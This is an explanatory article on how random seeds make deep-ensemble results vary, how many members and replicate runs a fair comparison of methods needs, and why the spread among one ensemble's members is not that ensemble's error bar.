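# Seed variance in deep ensembles: how many members and repeated runs a comparison of methods needs

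## Deep ensembles, random seeds and what a results table reports

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several neural networks that have the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's initial weights. The average is usually right more often than a single network. People also use ensembles to measure uncertainty, because a prediction deserves less trust when the networks disagree.

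Researchers have proposed many alternatives to deep ensembles, including some that need less compute, and they rank them in tables where the top scores often differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point. Retraining the same networks from new seeds also changes the scores, so a reader needs to know which random choices each score averages over.

### Training and averaging

Suppose the task is to sort photographs into classes. A researcher picks an architecture, sets a seed and trains a network on the full training set. Then she changes the seed and trains again from scratch, until she has M networks, the members of the ensemble. The runs do not depend on one another, so they can go in parallel. For a new image x, member m, with trained weights θₘ, outputs a probability for every class y. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average:

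p(y | x) = (1/M) × [ p(y | x, θ₁) + p(y | x, θ₂) + … + p(y | x, θ_M) ]

The class with the highest average probability becomes the predicted label. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (Hauptvogel and Igel, 2024) distinguishes this from a majority vote, in which each member votes only for its top class. The two methods can predict different labels. If three members give "cat" (against "dog") probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, cat wins the vote two to one, but its average probability is 0.40, so averaging predicts dog. When the task is to predict a quantity, each member outputs a mean and a variance. The ensemble's mean is the average of the members' means, and its variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means.

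An ensemble gains accuracy because its members' errors cancel. If five classifiers each err independently on 20% of inputs, three or more are wrong on only 5.8% of inputs, so a majority vote errs far less often than any one member. Hauptvogel and Igel call the assumption of independent errors idealized and unrealistic, and measurements on real networks support this.

### From 1990 to the present

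Ensembles of neural networks are older than deep learning. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) traces the idea to Hansen and Salamon, who showed in 1990 that committees of neural networks outperform their individual members. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), all at DeepMind, proposed the modern form in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over the weights and are harder to train.

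Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) trained every ensemble member on the whole training set. Bagging, an older technique that trains each member on a random resample of the data, made their results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Random starting weights and a random data order made the members different enough without bagging. They recommended five members (M = 5) by default.

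Their largest experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One network mislabelled 22.2% of the images, an ensemble of five 19.1% and an ensemble of ten 18.7%. If the networks' errors were independent, a vote among five would have mislabelled about 8% at most, so the members evidently share many of their mistakes. The ImageNet figures are given without a ±. A drop of three points hardly needs one, but going from nine members to ten lowered the error by only 0.05 points, and ten other networks might not have shown the same improvement.

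Ten years on, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for uncertainty estimates, and five members is still a common size. Their main reservation is that M members take M times the computing, memory and storage of one network. They add that the advantage narrows once individual members are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy. They also want methods to be compared using equal amounts of computing.

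The computation needed to train each member largely explains the range of ensemble sizes in recent work. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), on outlining brain tumours in scans, limits its ensemble to three members because one training run takes about 29 hours. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, could train ten members because their networks are much smaller.

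Weather forecasting is the most visible use of deep ensembles, but meteorologists count members differently. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, trained four networks and drew 14 forecasts from each by feeding in random noise. Meteorologists call the result a 56-member ensemble, but as a deep ensemble it has four members, one per trained network. According to Google's *WeatherNext 2*, independently trained networks with injected noise also produced forecasts for Search, Gemini and Pixel Weather. WeatherNext 3 succeeded that model in September 2026 (Google, *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*, 2026).

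### What a seed controls

A training program draws its random choices from a number generator, and the seed sets the generator's starting point. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, lists the main choices: the starting weights, the make-up of the minibatches (the small groups of examples used for each weight update), and dropout, which switches off randomly selected units during training. Image classifiers usually add random augmentation, such as flipping or cropping the pictures.

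Studies differ in how much of the training randomness a seed controls. In the crash-simulation work, seeds 0 to 9 set both the starting weights and the order of the data. Saran and colleagues, who classified cells by gene activity, used a separate network to compute a compressed description of each cell once, and varied the seed only for the small classifier on top. The spread between their classifiers therefore excludes any variation that retraining the separate network would have added.

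In some ensembles, the members differ in more than their random seed. In medical imaging, researchers often build an ensemble from the networks trained during cross-validation, each on a different part of the data. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) argues that such a group is no substitute for a deep ensemble for estimating uncertainty, because the differences between its members mix the effect of the data with the effect of the seed. It recommends that researchers report how they built their ensembles.

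Results can also vary between runs that use the same seed. Bethard points out that TensorFlow, a widely used software library, has a history of this problem, especially on graphics processors.

### Members and replicates

Researchers change the seed for different purposes, and the phrase "five seeds" fits more than one of them. Bethard went through 85 articles on language processing and found 13 that used seeds mainly to build an ensemble and 24 that used them to produce a distribution of scores for comparing models. (He considers the comparisons risky, since they leave every other setting of the model untouched.)

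An ensemble consists of M networks, called members. A replicate is one complete repetition of a method from fresh seeds, and R is the number of replicates. Each replicate of an ensemble method requires training M new members, so R replicates take M × R training runs.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) lists five seeds (42, 123, 2024, 777 and 314) for five image classifiers and averages the classifiers' probabilities, so each seed corresponds to one member of a single ensemble (M = 5). *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) uses no ensemble. It trains every model with three seeds and reports the mean of the three scores, so the seeds give three replicates of each model (R = 3).

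Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, used a deep ensemble of eight members to recognise industrial parts. They averaged its results over five independent runs, so one line of their table summarises forty networks. The deep ensemble's accuracy was 98.53 ± 0.09%. A batch ensemble, whose members share most of their weights and which takes a fraction of the resources to train, reached 98.65 ± 0.05%. The difference is about two images on their test set of 1,500, and Thuy and Benoit sensibly describe the methods as matching.

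Counting replicates correctly requires deciding what a single independent observation is. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a million data packets from one simulated run, which are not a million independent repetitions because they share one seed and one set of conditions. Treating them as independent is called pseudoreplication. The safe remedy is to reduce each independent run to one number and compute statistics across those numbers. For an ensemble method, that number is the score of a whole ensemble, so a larger test set or a larger M does not increase R.

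### What stands after the ±

The standard deviation measures how far single results typically lie from their average. It is computed from R scores by squaring each score's distance from the mean, adding the squares, dividing by R − 1 and taking the square root. Three replicates with accuracies of 81.4, 81.6 and 81.8% have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Dividing by R instead of R − 1 gives 0.16. With three runs the two versions differ by a factor of 1.22, so *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* specifies which one it uses.

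The standard error measures how far an average of R independent results typically lies from the true average. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of R, here 0.2/√3, or about 0.12 points. With twelve replicates, the standard deviation would stay at roughly 0.2, but the standard error would fall to about 0.06.

An unlabelled ± can mean either the standard deviation or the standard error. The 2024 checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to make clear which one they report and to name the source of the variation, such as the starting weights or the split of the data into training and test sets (quoted in Recht, 2025, *standard error of what now*).

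A table in the 2016 paper on deep ensembles shows why such a rule is useful. It compares errors in predicting Boston house prices over 20 different splits of the data, and gives 3.28 ± 1.00 for deep ensembles, 2.97 ± 0.85 for a dropout method and 3.01 ± 0.18 for a Bayesian method, the last two copied from earlier papers. The Bayesian method's ± figure is probably a standard error and the other two standard deviations, because 0.85 divided by √20 is 0.19, close to the Bayesian method's 0.18. A reader who took all three for the same statistic could think the Bayesian method was about five times steadier than the others.

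### The scores themselves

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that receive the right label. It ignores the probabilities, so papers on uncertainty add other scores.

| Score | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and what happened; lower is better | Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, first class correct: 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14 |
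| Log-likelihood | Average logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer; higher is better | The same prediction scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, computed in bins of confidence; lower is better | Of 100 predictions at 90% confidence, 84 are right: a gap of 0.06 in that bin |
| AUROC | Probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one; higher is better | Familiar inputs score 0.1 and 0.4, unfamiliar ones 0.3 and 0.8: three of the four pairs are in the right order, so 0.75 |

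Conventions differ between papers. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide the Brier score by the number of classes, which turns the 0.14 in the example into 0.047. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, their single network scores 0.000317 instead of 0.317. Many authors report the negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the ECE is sensitive to bin size. An advantage of the Brier score and the log-likelihood is that they are proper scoring rules, meaning that no prediction has a better expected score than the true probabilities.

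### Two methods, 0.2 points apart

The table below is an invented example. Methods A and B each have one ensemble of five members, and the test set has 10,000 images. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Method (invented data) | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Per-member mean | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.1 | 79.6 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 81.6 |
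| B | 80.3 | 79.8 | 79.9 | 80.6 | 79.9 | 80.1 | 81.8 |

The per-member mean is the average of the members' individual scores. The last column gives the score of their combined prediction, which is why it can be higher than any single member's score.

B leads by 0.2 percentage points, or 20 images in 10,000, and many papers would print its result in bold. The table took ten training runs, but R is 1 for each method because each has only one ensemble score, which is not enough to compute a standard deviation. The members' accuracies span 0.8 points within each method, but that range describes variation between single networks, and the claim is about ensembles.

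Suppose someone trains five new members for each method. The new ensembles might score 81.5 for A and 81.8 for B, which would widen B's lead, or 81.7 and 81.6, which would reverse it. The table does not rule out either outcome. What evidence, and how many further runs, would show that the 0.2-point difference comes from the method and not from the seeds?

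## Why identical training runs score differently, and by how much

Whether a 0.2-point lead deserves attention depends on how much the scores of two runs of the same method usually differ. Several researchers have measured this by training the same network hundreds or thousands of times, changing only the seed. Most of them used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 photographs reserved for testing.

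### One changed weight is enough

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, gave each source of randomness its own seed and varied one source at a time. For each source, they trained a 14-layer classifier 100 times, reaching about 90% accuracy. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, and 0.23 when only the augmentation varied. Even rounding differences in cuDNN, a library of fast routines for graphics processors, gave 0.22. When all the sources varied together, the standard deviation was 0.26.

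If the four sources contributed independently, their variances would add, giving a standard deviation of 0.47, which is more than the actual total. Apparently any one source alone produces nearly all the variation.

To test how small a change could make scores vary, Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight in the first layer by the smallest step that a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept every other random choice fixed. Across 100 runs, the standard deviation was still 0.21 points. On ImageNet, it was 0.09 points with the one-bit change and 0.10 when all the random choices varied, though each figure comes from only 20 runs.

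A tiny difference between two training runs grows because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Changing one weight in the tenth decimal place slightly alters the network's outputs on the first minibatch, which alters the gradient and so the updates to many other weights. In one pair that Summers and Dinneen followed, the accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch (one pass through the training data), 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. Both networks ended near 90% accuracy, but pairs of this kind disagree on 10.6% of the test images, almost as many as pairs that share only the training recipe.

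The one-bit change did not alter any test predictions in linear models, because they have a single best solution and training returns to it after a small disturbance. Adding one hidden layer raised the standard deviation to 0.28 points.

Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, replicated the result by multiplying one random weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs the altered network and its twin disagreed on 5.14% of test images, against 5.19% for two networks with entirely different seeds. In short training runs the small change did less, producing 7.0 to 7.5% disagreement against about 8.5%. Likewise, after four epochs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points where full randomness gave 0.45, but after 64 epochs the figures were 0.158 and 0.160. Differences in training length may be one reason why earlier studies disagreed about which source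 matters most. (Bouthillier and colleagues, for example, reported in 2021 that data order mattered more than the initial weights.)

The timing of the disturbance matters too. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that slightly changing one weight at the very start of training reliably leads two runs to different solutions, and that the same change has far less effect once training is 0.5% complete. Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, saw almost undiminished variation in runs that were identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs. The experiments differ, though, because after the split Kwok and colleagues fed both copies the same data in the same order, while Summers and Dinneen let the random choices differ at every step.

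Language models behave similarly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the final loss of 300-million-parameter models from five runs per condition. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so these figures are indistinguishable.

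Giving methods A and B the same seed therefore does not make chance affect their scores equally, because any difference between the methods changes the weights by far more than one bit.

### The spread over thousands of seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small CIFAR-10 network with each of the first 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds per run. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Longer training did not remove the variation. Over 500 seeds, runs twice as long averaged 90.70% with a standard deviation of 0.20 points, and their accuracy had stopped rising well before training ended.

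Picard's main worry is the 1.82-point gap between the best and worst seeds, which is large enough to pass for a publishable advance. The gap is less alarming than it sounds, because a range widens as the number of runs grows. Ten thousand draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.23 points typically span about 1.8 points, so these extremes need no special explanation. The standard deviation shows better how much two ordinary runs will differ, and it is large enough to matter. Picard notes that results near 90.5% and near 91.0% were both common in the longer runs.

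He also concludes that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. That is a separate claim, because a high score on one set of 10,000 images may be due only to the choice of images.

### Lucky seeds on half the test set

Jordan's study has enough runs to distinguish luck from quality. He trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs, 60,000 times each, and kept every prediction. The standard deviation of test accuracy fell from 1.87 percentage points at 0 epochs to 0.56 at 4, 0.19 at 16 and 0.15 at 64, where the average accuracy was 94.42%. Even at 64 epochs, the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

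He then split the test set into halves of 5,000 images and scored every network on both. If some seeds produce better networks, the runs that lead on one half should also lead on the other. They did after four epochs, but after 64 the link had almost vanished, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, the top quarter of runs on the first half must have led there by roughly a quarter of a point, but their lead on the second half was 0.02 points.

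So for fully trained networks of this kind, Picard's seeds are mostly not intrinsically better. Searching for a good seed selects networks that suit the test images used in the search and brings almost no gain on new images.

### The variance under independent errors

Jordan's explanation is that each run makes its errors independently from image to image. For a given run, let eᵢ be 1 if the network gets test image i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Let εᵢ be the share of all runs that get image i wrong. The run's error rate on n images is the average of the eᵢ, and the variance of an average is

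Var(error rate) = (1/n²) × [ sum over i of Var(eᵢ) + sum over all pairs i ≠ j of Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) ]

A quantity that is 1 with probability εᵢ and 0 otherwise has variance εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). If a mistake on one image makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely, every covariance is zero and only the first sum remains:

Var(error rate) = (1/n²) × [ ε₁(1 − ε₁) + ε₂(1 − ε₂) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ) ]

An image adds nothing to this sum if every run gets it right or every run gets it wrong. The noise comes from images that some runs get right and others get wrong, and an image adds the most, 0.25, when half the runs fail on it.

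Jordan illustrates the independence assumption with two test images. Of the 60,000 networks trained for 64 epochs, 36.2% classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If these outcomes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. For the whole test set, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and he measured 0.149. Accuracy would vary by about this much if separate coin tosses decided whether each of 840 of the 10,000 images was classified correctly and the rest came out the same way in every run.

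"Independent" here means that once the difficulty of each image is known, a failure on one image gives almost no information about how the same run will do on the next. The members of an ensemble still share many of their mistakes, because εᵢ is high for the hard images in every run.

### How much the true accuracy varies

Test-set variance measures how much runs differ in score on one fixed, finite test set. Distribution-wise variance measures how much the same runs would differ in accuracy on unlimited data from the same source.

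A run with better true accuracy would do better on many images at once, so errors on different images would have positive covariances. Jordan proves that one can therefore estimate the distribution-wise variance by subtracting the variance under independent errors from the measured variance and multiplying by n/(n − 1). With the rounded figures above, 0.149² − 0.145² is about 0.0012, which gives a standard deviation of 0.034 points. Jordan's own estimate is 0.033.

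| Training (Jordan's measurements) | Standard deviation on the test set, in points | Distribution-wise standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| ImageNet, 100 epochs | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 |

The method needs many runs because it takes the difference between two nearly equal numbers. For CIFAR-10 at 64 epochs, the excess is about 5% of the total variance, and it takes about 700 runs to reduce the uncertainty in the measured variance to that size. The CIFAR-10 estimate is reliable because it uses 60,000 runs, but the ImageNet estimate uses 1,000 and is rougher. The three to five runs in an ordinary paper are too few to make this separation.

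### Predicting the noise from the error rate

The formula that uses εᵢ also needs many runs. For two-class tasks, Jordan derives a shortcut that needs only the error rate. It assumes that the runs taken together are calibrated, meaning that among the images that 30% of networks call "cat", 30% are cats.

Take an image that a share q of the runs labels positive. By calibration, it is positive with probability q. A random run is wrong about it if the run says positive and the truth is negative, which has probability q(1 − q), or the reverse, which has the same probability. The expected error is therefore 2q(1 − q). The variance of the error between runs is q(1 − q) whichever label is correct, which is exactly half the expected error. Averaged over the test set, and leaving out the small distribution-wise part, this gives

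Var(error rate) ≈ error / (2n)

With 5% error and 10,000 test examples, the variance is 0.05/20,000 = 0.0000025, so the standard deviation is 0.0016, or about 0.16 percentage points. With 20% error, as for the single networks in the invented comparison of methods A and B, the standard deviation is 0.32 points.

Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks built from CIFAR-10, and it accounted for 99.6% of the differences in variance between them. The better-known binomial formula for variance, error × (1 − error)/n, gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points in the 5% example. It treats every image as equally likely to be misclassified, although most images are classified the same way in nearly every run. On the full ten-class task, it overstates the variance by a factor of about 2.5.

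For k classes, Jordan proves that the expected variance is at least error/(nk). This bound is loose when there are many classes. It gives a standard deviation of 0.07 points for his CIFAR-10 networks, half of what he measured, and less than 0.01 points for ImageNet. The two-class formula, error/(2n), is more useful as a rough ceiling. Under the same calibration condition, the variance from finite-sample noise with more than two classes cannot exceed it. This ceiling corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.17 points for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, compared with measured values of 0.149 and 0.118.

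Two runs are enough to check the calibration condition roughly. If it holds, the two networks disagree on about as many images as each gets wrong, a result Jordan credits to Jiang and colleagues (2021). In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, the networks had an error of 10.0% and disagreed on 10.7% of images.

Training setups with similar accuracy can still differ in variance between runs. Jordan lowered the accuracy of his CIFAR-10 training to about 87.5% in two separate ways, by removing 80% of the training data and by removing the augmentation. The version without augmentation had over 3.5 times the variance of the other. Changing the augmentation may therefore change the noise as well as the score, so the baseline's standard deviation is not a safe estimate for the new setup.

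### Where seeds do change the true accuracy

Unstable training is one exception to the rule that seeds barely matter for quality. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018 in a base and a large version. Jordan fine-tuned each version 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the test scores of both varied between runs. The base version's scores varied mostly because the test set is small. The 15% of its runs that scored highest on the validation data were only 0.09 points above average on the test data. Nearly all the variation in the large version's scores reflects real differences in quality, so a run that does well on one set of sentences tends to do well on another.

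A high learning rate can have a similar but smaller effect. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value, the standard deviation on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated distribution-wise variance grew fivefold.

The most important exception for work on uncertainty is shifted test data, which differ systematically from the training data. Jordan tested his 1,000 ImageNet networks on other collections. On ImageNet-V2, which its makers designed to match the original, the distribution-wise standard deviation was 0.071 points. It was 0.179 on ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions), 0.181 on ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch. The distribution-wise variance on ImageNet-Sketch was 58 times that on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

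Researchers usually test uncertainty methods on shifted or unfamiliar data, where reliable uncertainty estimates matter most. A larger test set would reduce the finite-sample noise, but two networks that differ only in their seed would still typically differ by about 0.36 points with unlimited sketches. Networks that did well on the sketches tended to do slightly better on ImageNet-R, which also contains sketch-like pictures, but not on ObjectNet, so a seed that helps on sketches does not make a network robust in general.

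### Is one run enough?

Jordan (2023), the preprint of the study, concludes that if all runs have nearly the same true accuracy, practitioners "can confidently execute just a single run per configuration". This is sound advice for someone who wants one good classifier, because on ordinary CIFAR-10 images the next seed would be better or worse by at most a few hundredths of a point.

The advice fails for someone who wants to know which of two methods is better, because researchers observe the score on a fixed test set, not the true accuracy, and that score carries the full 0.149 points of noise. The difference between two single runs carries √2 times as much, or 0.21 points. If two methods have the same average accuracy on the test set, one run of each will still show a gap of 0.2 points or more about a third of the time. If one method is 0.2 points better on average, the other will still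 score higher in roughly one such comparison out of six.

Testing both methods on the same images removes the luck of drawing an easy or hard test set, but it does not remove the noise between runs, because runs still differ on borderline images. Averaging over more runs reduces this noise, as does using a larger test set. Under the two-class formula, the difference between two single networks has a standard deviation of √(error/n), which can be estimated from the error rate before repeating any runs. With one run of each method, a gap much smaller than this cannot be distinguished from noise.

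### Seeds compared with new training data

The training examples could also have been different, and a claim that one method beats another is usually meant to hold for other training sets as well as other seeds.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared the influence of the seed with that of the training data. They simulated collecting new data with a bootstrap that gives every training example a random weight. For CIFAR-10, they made 25 reweighted training sets and trained 25 networks with different seeds on each. For each test image, they then split the disagreement among the predictions into disagreement between seeds on the same training set and disagreement between training sets after averaging over seeds.

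The data part was smaller than the seed part on every task. On average it was 0.11 times the seed part for CIFAR-10, 0.30 times for ImageNet and 0.37 times for a collection of news articles. It was largest, at 0.66 times, for a medical task with only 900 training images of skin lesions. This order makes sense because a single example has more influence in a small data set. The ImageNet ratio may be somewhat too high because averaging over only ten seeds leaves some seed variation in the data part.

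These ratios describe predictions on single images, not accuracy scores, so they cannot be used to widen a ± in a results table. They do suggest that rerunning a method with new seeds on the same data captures most of the variation when the data set is large, but misses a substantial part when it has a few hundred examples.

### What a shared pretrained model leaves unvaried

For the news articles and the skin lesions, Jain and Bates started from pretrained models, as most researchers now do. Pretraining trains a large model once on general data, and fine-tuning briefly continues the training on a researcher's own task. A fine-tuning seed controls the order of the task data, the dropout and the initial weights of any new layers. Every run starts from the same pretrained weights and therefore shares the random choices made in pretraining.

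In his ImageNet experiment, Picard fine-tuned three pretrained models with 50 seeds each and found standard deviations of about 0.1 points and ranges of up to 0.46. He argues that these figures understate the variation, because all runs of a model start from the same pretrained weights.

Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable against small disturbances than networks with random weights. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to settle in the same basin, a connected region of weights with low loss, so an ensemble of them lacks the diversity it needs.

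Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, put numbers on the loss of diversity. They trained small language models that shared the first part of their training and then continued on the remaining data in different orders. Their measure of diversity is how far the loss falls when the members' predictions are pooled, which is zero for members that always agree. Compared with fully independent members, the share of diversity that disappears is about

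0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

Sharing the first 2.5% of training removes about 17% of the diversity. Sharing half removes 63%, and sharing 90% removes about 82%, although the last figure is an extrapolation beyond the tested branching points.

LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains only small added matrices, reduces diversity further. Pairs of LoRA models had between a quarter and half the diversity of pairs trained from the same starting point with all weights updated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mention a study by Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) that reports good diversity for LoRA ensembles. That study compared them with other networks fine-tuned from one shared model, so the two results are compatible.

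Networks trained from different seeds can learn nearly the same function with very different weights, so comparing weights can hide their similarity. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) describes 15 sets of added matrices, trained from different seeds on one model that predicts brain activity. The weight changes from any two seeds were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.026, but the resulting changes in the predictions correlated at 0.934.

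It would be natural to conclude that fine-tuned models also score nearly the same from seed to seed. They often do not. *Weight Averaging at Small Budgets Confounds Formula-Labeled Pretraining in Microstructure-Property Regression* (2026) covers five networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint to predict the conductivity of materials. Their errors were so strongly correlated that the five carried the information of 1.01 networks, yet their individual test errors ranged from 0.0517 to 0.0711. Networks can miss in the same direction on the same examples and still differ in how far they miss. (The case is extreme, partly because the training procedure averaged the weights over time and so kept some of the shared starting weights in every final network.)

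Large language models can vary even more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA to teach Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 questions. Finite-sample noise on such a test should be around one point, so the low score reflects a real difference between the models. The low-scoring model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. The standard deviation across runs is 4.4 points, but with only three runs its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7. Repeating the run with different seeds overturned five conclusions about training data and recipes that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had already written down.

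The spread between seeds also depends on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports accuracy variances over five seeds for standard language tasks. The corresponding standard deviations range from 0.3 points on QQP, a large set of question pairs, to 4.3 points on RTE, a small test of logical inference. Some of this difference is finite-sample noise. RTE has 277 validation examples, and at 20% error the two-class formula gives a standard deviation of 1.9 points for a set of that size.

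A claim about a pretraining method needs repeated pretraining runs, which are rare because they take a lot of compute. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine new seeds to each of five small language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most of the 50 runs trained similarly, but a few were clear outliers, which a single run per size could not have revealed. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) reports repeated fine-tuning and repeated pretraining separately. One table covers three fine-tuning runs of a single checkpoint, with standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.57 points, and another covers three separate pretraining runs, each fine-tuned once. Only the second table can support a claim about the pretraining method, because the standard deviations in the first come from fine-tuning the same checkpoint.

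## Why the spread among members is not the error bar of the ensemble

The spread among the members of one ensemble cannot show how much ensembles vary, just as repeated fine-tuning of one checkpoint cannot show how much pretraining runs vary. It is still tempting to report the members' spread after an ensemble's score, because it requires no extra training runs.

### Three error bars

In the invented example, method A's five members scored 80.1, 79.6, 80.4, 79.9 and 80.0%, and their combined prediction scored 81.6%. If the researcher trains three more ensembles of five, and they score 81.3, 81.8 and 81.5%, she can then compute three different numbers, any of which could appear after a ±.

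| Quantity | Method A (invented data), in points | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of member scores | 0.29 | How far a single network typically lies from the per-member mean |
| Standard deviation of ensemble scores over R = 4 replicates | 0.21 | How far one ensemble of five typically lies from the average ensemble of five |
| Standard error of the mean ensemble score | 0.21/√4 = 0.10 | How far the mean of four ensembles typically lies from the true average |

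Dividing the members' standard deviation of 0.29 by √5 gives 0.13, which is the standard error of the per-member mean of 80.0%. It can't serve as the ensemble's error bar, because researchers rank ensembles by the score of their combined predictions, not by the mean score of their members.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show that when all runs share one test set, the standard deviation of their scores already includes the noise from borderline items, so that noise needs no separate allowance. But if the test images happen to suit one method, the standard deviation misses that advantage because every replicate shares it, and adding replicates will not reveal it.

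Published tables often give only the spread among members. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), on insurance pricing, reports the test deviance (an error measure, lower is better) of one network trained with five seeds. The mean is 0.28939 and the standard deviation is 0.00021, while the ensemble of all five scores 0.28903. The table correctly labels the standard deviation as that of single seeds. But there is only one ensemble, so if a rival ensemble scored 0.28890, the 0.00021 could not show whether the rival was better or the difference was due to chance.

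*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), on diagnosing pneumonia in children, combines three seeds into one ensemble for each of four architectures. Average precision rose by 0.0048, 0.0032 and 0.0031 for three of them and fell by 0.0010 for the fourth. The paper describes the gains as largest for the weakest networks, but the second-strongest network gained the most. It also describes the fall as within noise, but each architecture has only one ensemble, so there are no replicates from which to measure that noise.

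Using many seeds does not by itself solve the problem. Jain and Bates averaged over at least 10 seeds, usually 25, within each estimate. Repeating the experiments five times would have meant training 5 × 650 × 4 = 13,000 models, which they considered prohibitive.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained ten copies of the image classifier WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The ten networks had a mean accuracy of 81.51%, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Their ensemble scored 84.69%. The gain of 3.18 points is about twenty times the standard deviation, so the ensemble's accuracy cannot be predicted from "81.51 ± 0.16".

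Accuracy depends only on how many examples a network gets wrong, not on which ones. If three networks classify three images and each gets a different one wrong, every network scores 67%, the standard deviation of their scores is zero, and a majority vote gets all three images right. If they all miss the same image, the standard deviation is still zero, but the vote scores only 67%.

Allen-Zhu and Li's other experiments show the same thing on real networks. They trained ten further networks to reproduce the ensemble's output probabilities instead of the plain labels, a technique called knowledge distillation. These networks had the same standard deviation, 0.16 points, around a mean of 83.75%, but combining them added only 1.12 points. On artificial data with a bell-shaped distribution, the standard deviation was larger, 0.5 to 1.0 points, and combining networks did not help at all. Microsoft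 Research's explanation, in its summary of the work, is that different seeds lead networks to learn different features of the same object, such as a car's wheels or its headlights, and the ensemble collects them.

*Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) provides an even closer comparison. It trained one group of small networks in which only the data order varied and another in which the initial weights varied as well. Single networks in the two groups had nearly identical scores, at 90.82 ± 0.55% and 90.81 ± 0.56%, but the ensembles scored 91.73% and 92.36% respectively. In a third group, only the initial weights varied. Its standard deviation was just 0.30 points, yet its ensemble also scored 91.73%.

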